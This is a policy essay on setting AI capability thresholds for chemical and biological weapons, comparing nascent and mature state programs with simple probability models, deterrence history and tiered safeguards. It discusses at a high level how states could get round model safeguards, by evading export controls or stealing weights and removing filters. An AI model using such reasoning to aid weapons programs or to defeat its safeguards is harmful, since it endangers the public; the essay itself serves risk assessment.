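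The burden of an early threshold depends on the safeguards, though, and would probably be small for most scientists but heavy for a few. Anthropic's policy already allows trusted users to be exempt from some of its filters, so a university virologist can continue work that an anonymous customer could not. This helps scientists at well-known institutions in rich countries more than others. A biologist at a state laboratory in a country suspected of wanting weapons would find it hard to become a trusted user, even for honest work on a local disease.

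Many more states could start a program than have a mature one, so a threshold based on nascent programs covers the situation that has come up most often. But many of the states with small programs wanted poisons for assassination and would have had little use for a model that helped with mass-casualty weapons. The number of relevant nascent programs is therefore smaller than the historical count suggests, although probably still larger than the number of mature programs.

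A nascent program can get the larger gains only if its government has already provided money, buildings and competent managers. Funding alone is not enough, as Iraq showed in the 1970s when it paid for an institute and got nothing from it. A developer that assumes a well-funded nascent program when most are poor will overestimate how much its model helps them.

Another objection is that the nascent threshold would merge with one for expert teams. A state that has hired some recent PhDs and given them a few million dollars looks much like a private group with the same people and money, so calling it a state may add nothing. Whether the thresholds merge depends on the rule. Suppose both have *k* = 0.2, but the private group has *m* = 0.2 because it must hide from the police and cannot import equipment openly, while the state has *m* = 0.8. The two thresholds coincide under the doubling rule,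 but under the ten-point rule they are 0.63 for the private group and 0.16 for the state. A developer that used 0.63 for both would notice the danger from states much too late.

Mauroni is skeptical of the whole subject, but his argument in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* gives some indirect support for using nascent programs as the reference. He asks why a state with a biological program would want an AI-designed agent when well-known agents would serve its purposes and might be harder to trace. He concludes that governments should concentrate on intelligence about hostile actors instead of regulating models. But if he is right about what states want, the states with the most to gain from AI are those with nascent programs, which are still learning to make the known agents.

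### The case for a mature reference

The case for using a mature program as the reference is based on the worst outcomes that AI assistance could lead to. A mature program could turn a good new design into a weapon, while a nascent program with the same design might never develop it beyond the laboratory.

In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) give this idea a mathematical form. They ask whether the many weak actors or the few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk, and treat an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. They argue that a powerful actor would probably be behind an attack, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly overtake powerful ones as the greater risk.

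If, for example, a powerful actor has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step and a weak actor has a 30% chance, the powerful actor is 729 times as likely to complete six steps. It is therefore more dangerous than a hundred weak actors combined. With only two steps, it is nine times as likely to succeed, and the hundred weak actors are more dangerous. Millions of individuals may be able to attempt an attack, but there are only a handful of state programs, so weaker states have little advantage in numbers. Mature programs would therefore account for most of the risk from states unless AI greatly reduced the number of steps.

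But this argument is about total risk, and a threshold is about the risk that AI adds. A mature program might account for most of the danger from states both before and after a model's release, even if the model changed almost nothing.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues more strongly that only powerful actors matter. Montague, a scholar at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, means to correct Sandberg and Nelson, who in his view attribute most of the danger to the many weak actors. They state nearly the opposite in their abstract for long chains, but his main point does not depend on that reading. He thinks the hardest step toward a new self-spreading agent, by an enormous margin, is finding out how it would behave in the real world. In his view, only a highly resourced actor that meant to do harm could manage this, and the effort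 would be large enough for intelligence agencies to notice. He therefore prefers intelligence work to access controls, which restrict many harmless scientists.

If Montague is right, the mature reference is the correct one for the gravest weapons, but an AI threshold based on it would measure little. He says the hard step depends on real-world data, which no amount of intelligence, artificial or otherwise, can replace. In the calculation, that step belongs to *m*, so a mature program with *m* = 0.05 for such a weapon could gain at most five percentage points from any model. His estimate of the difficulty is a judgment, though, since he presents the theory as a substitute for missing empirical evidence. Sandberg and Nelson agree that the hardest step sets the limit, but they do not identify it as the one Montague describes.

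A threshold based on a mature program may also be triggered too late. A model that can help experienced weapons scientists invent something new will often have been useful to beginners for some time, and a developer with no other threshold would have done nothing about that. This sequence isn't certain, because experts can make use of an unreliable model that would mislead a beginner.

Outsiders also can't observe what a mature program can already do. If a developer believes that such a program has a 1% chance of getting a new weapon and that its model raises this to 3%, it would conclude that the chance had tripled. But if the true starting point was 2%, the chance rose by only half, and the model should not have crossed a doubling threshold. The uncertainty matters much less for a well-funded beginner. If its *k* is between 0.1 and 0.3, a model that closes half the gap adds between 28 and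 36 percentage points, so the developer reaches the same decision under the ten-point rule.

Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in the TIME essay *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that companies have concentrated too much on the lone terrorist with a virus and neglected states and organized groups. Rebecca Hersman once ran the American agency that works to reduce threats from weapons of mass destruction, and Cassidy Nelson co-wrote the 2020 paper on powerful and weak actors. They say companies lack the classified intelligence to judge threats from states and groups, while governments lack the companies' knowledge of their models and of suspicious users. They propose partnerships in which people with security clearances would see both kinds of information. Mauroni doubts that this will ever happen. Without it, a developer that uses a mature state program as its reference would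 have to guess what such a program can do.

### Deterrence and the likelihood of use

A state that succeeds in building a weapon may not use it, so the expected harm from deliberate use depends on the chance that it would. This chance may differ between beginners and mature programs. If a mature state were half as likely as a beginner to use its new weapon, the weapon would have to be 32 times as harmful, instead of 16, to produce the same added expected harm.

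States have good reason to hesitate over the gravest weapons, since a contagious agent could spread back to the country that released it and an enemy with nuclear weapons might retaliate. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* compares the chance that a state would deliberately release a catastrophic agent to the chance that it would deliberately use nuclear weapons. The post notes that state programs have mostly preferred agents that do not spread from person to person, but treats this as only limited reassurance because the Soviet Union worked on highly contagious ones.

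States' use of chemical and biological weapons has not closely tracked the maturity of their programs. Iraq and Syria repeatedly used their mature chemical weapons against enemies and civilians who could not retaliate in kind on the same scale. Iraq did not use its immature biological weapons in 1991, when it faced a coalition that included nuclear powers. The Soviet Union and the United States are not known to have used their far more advanced biological weapons in war. These cases suggest that the enemy's ability to retaliate mattered at least as much as how advanced the program was, so a state with a nascent program and a weaker neighbor could be more dangerous than a superpower facing its equal.

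A state might also invade a neighbor and rely on its biological weapons to deter others from intervening, as nuclear states sometimes do with their arsenals. The invasion would cause harm even if the state never used the weapons, but a formula that counts deaths from biological attacks would not include that harm.

The forum post attributes more than 80% of its estimated risk from state programs to accidental or unauthorized release. If that is roughly right, a calculation based only on deliberate attacks leaves out most of that risk. The figure is a personal estimate for catastrophes that would kill a substantial fraction of humanity, and the post warns readers not to take its numbers too literally.

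An accident requires only a dangerous agent, so a program could cause one well before it had a usable weapon. This slightly strengthens the case for a nascent reference, particularly since a hurried new program may neglect safety, as Iraq did at Al Hakam. But most new programs start with agents that do not spread between people, which limits the damage an accident could do. A mature program is more likely to hold contagious agents and has more people handling them, so it probably remains the greater concern for the largest accidents.

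### A resource profile in place of a named state

A developer can describe the money, people and facilities that a program has without choosing a particular country, as Anthropic's current policy does with the team of recent PhDs it describes. New intelligence about a country then does not change the threshold, and the developer can recruit people who fit the profile and test them.

A profile works only if it fixes both *k* and *m*. Money and degrees indicate a fair amount about expertise but little about imports, secrecy, test sites or how long the sponsor will wait. Two programs could therefore fit the same short description, and the developer could cross its ten-point threshold at 0.16 or 0.63 depending on which one it had in mind. Raman and colleagues recommend comparing risks with an "appropriate" base case. For a state, that case has to cover the whole program, including its aim and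 the type of weapon.

A developer under commercial pressure could also write a profile of a program so expert, or so short of equipment, that no model would help it enough to cross the threshold. Publishing the profile before testing would make this harder, as would using two or three profiles and reporting the largest gain. A profile may not resemble any real state, but this is a limited drawback because a country's name is ambiguous too. A detailed profile seems better than a named state in nearly every respect.

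### Separate references for chemistry and biology

Hersman and Nelson argue that tests for pandemic viruses are a poor substitute for tests on chemical weapons, because the technical steps have little in common. They complained in February 2026 that some companies published results only for pandemics. Anthropic has since described some work with chemical experts, though much less than in biology.

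The calculation supports separate references for chemical and biological programs. A chemical beginner with reasonably skilled chemists but few materials (*k* = 0.5, *m* = 0.2) has a 10% chance of success. An AI model would have to supply all the missing expertise to meet either rule, whereas for a well-funded biological beginner it would meet the ten-point rule by supplying a sixth. If the model instead helped the chemical program get around export controls and raised *m* from 0.2 to 0.4, the program's chance of success would double with no improvement in its chemistry. A chemical threshold should therefore cover help with purchasing and evading export controls, which a test of scientific questions would miss.

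Separate references would also allow separate standards of harm. Anthropic's comparison with COVID-19 suits contagious agents but rules out practically every chemical program. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, sets a far lower bar. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. The sarin attack on Ghouta killed more than 1,000 people. A chemical threshold could fall between the COVID-19 and SB 53 standards and still cover only serious weapons.

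The objections to separate biological and chemical thresholds are mostly practical. Developers would need more tests and more specialists, and there is little public evidence on how much AI helps chemists. Toxins would have to be classified as either biological or chemical. These problems seem manageable, given that the joint threshold now does so little to address chemical risks.

### Two thresholds with different safeguards

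A developer could also keep both references and attach different safeguards to each. A model would cross the lower threshold if it substantially helped a nascent program, even with known weapons, and the higher one if it gave a mature program a meaningful chance of developing a new, more dangerous weapon. Anthropic already has two chemical and biological thresholds, but neither covers a state team of PhDs working on a known agent. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, before its threshold for automated research, and the same reasoning applies to chemical and biological weapons.

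The lower threshold would call mainly for controls on use, such as filters, checks on who is asking, and monitoring for coordinated accounts. The higher threshold would call for stronger protection against theft of the model and perhaps limits on who gets it at all. Anterola and colleagues express such choices as a multiplier on expected harm, and the multiplier falls as access becomes more restricted.

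Safeguards should differ for a state that can steal a model. Suppose, in another invented example, that filters stop 90% of the state's attempts to misuse a model, but it has a 20% chance of stealing a copy and removing the filters. Its effective access is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28% of what it would be with no safeguards. Filters that stop 99% of attempts would reduce this only to about 21%, while cutting the chance of theft to 5% with the original filters would reduce it to about 15%. Once the filters are fairly good, a developer worried about capable states gains more from better security than from better filters.

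Using two thresholds, one for each reference, would weaken the main objections to both. An early warning would hinder science less if it led to identity checks and monitoring instead of broad refusals. A late warning would be less dangerous if the developer already had basic protections in place. The higher threshold would still depend on a baseline that the developer can't observe. A government could tell the developer whether a model had crossed that threshold without revealing what it knew about any foreign program, but the developer would have to trust the answer.

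Models might also cross the thresholds out of order. The developer would have to test for both from the start, because if it tested for the higher threshold only after a model had crossed the lower one, it would miss a model that helped only experts.
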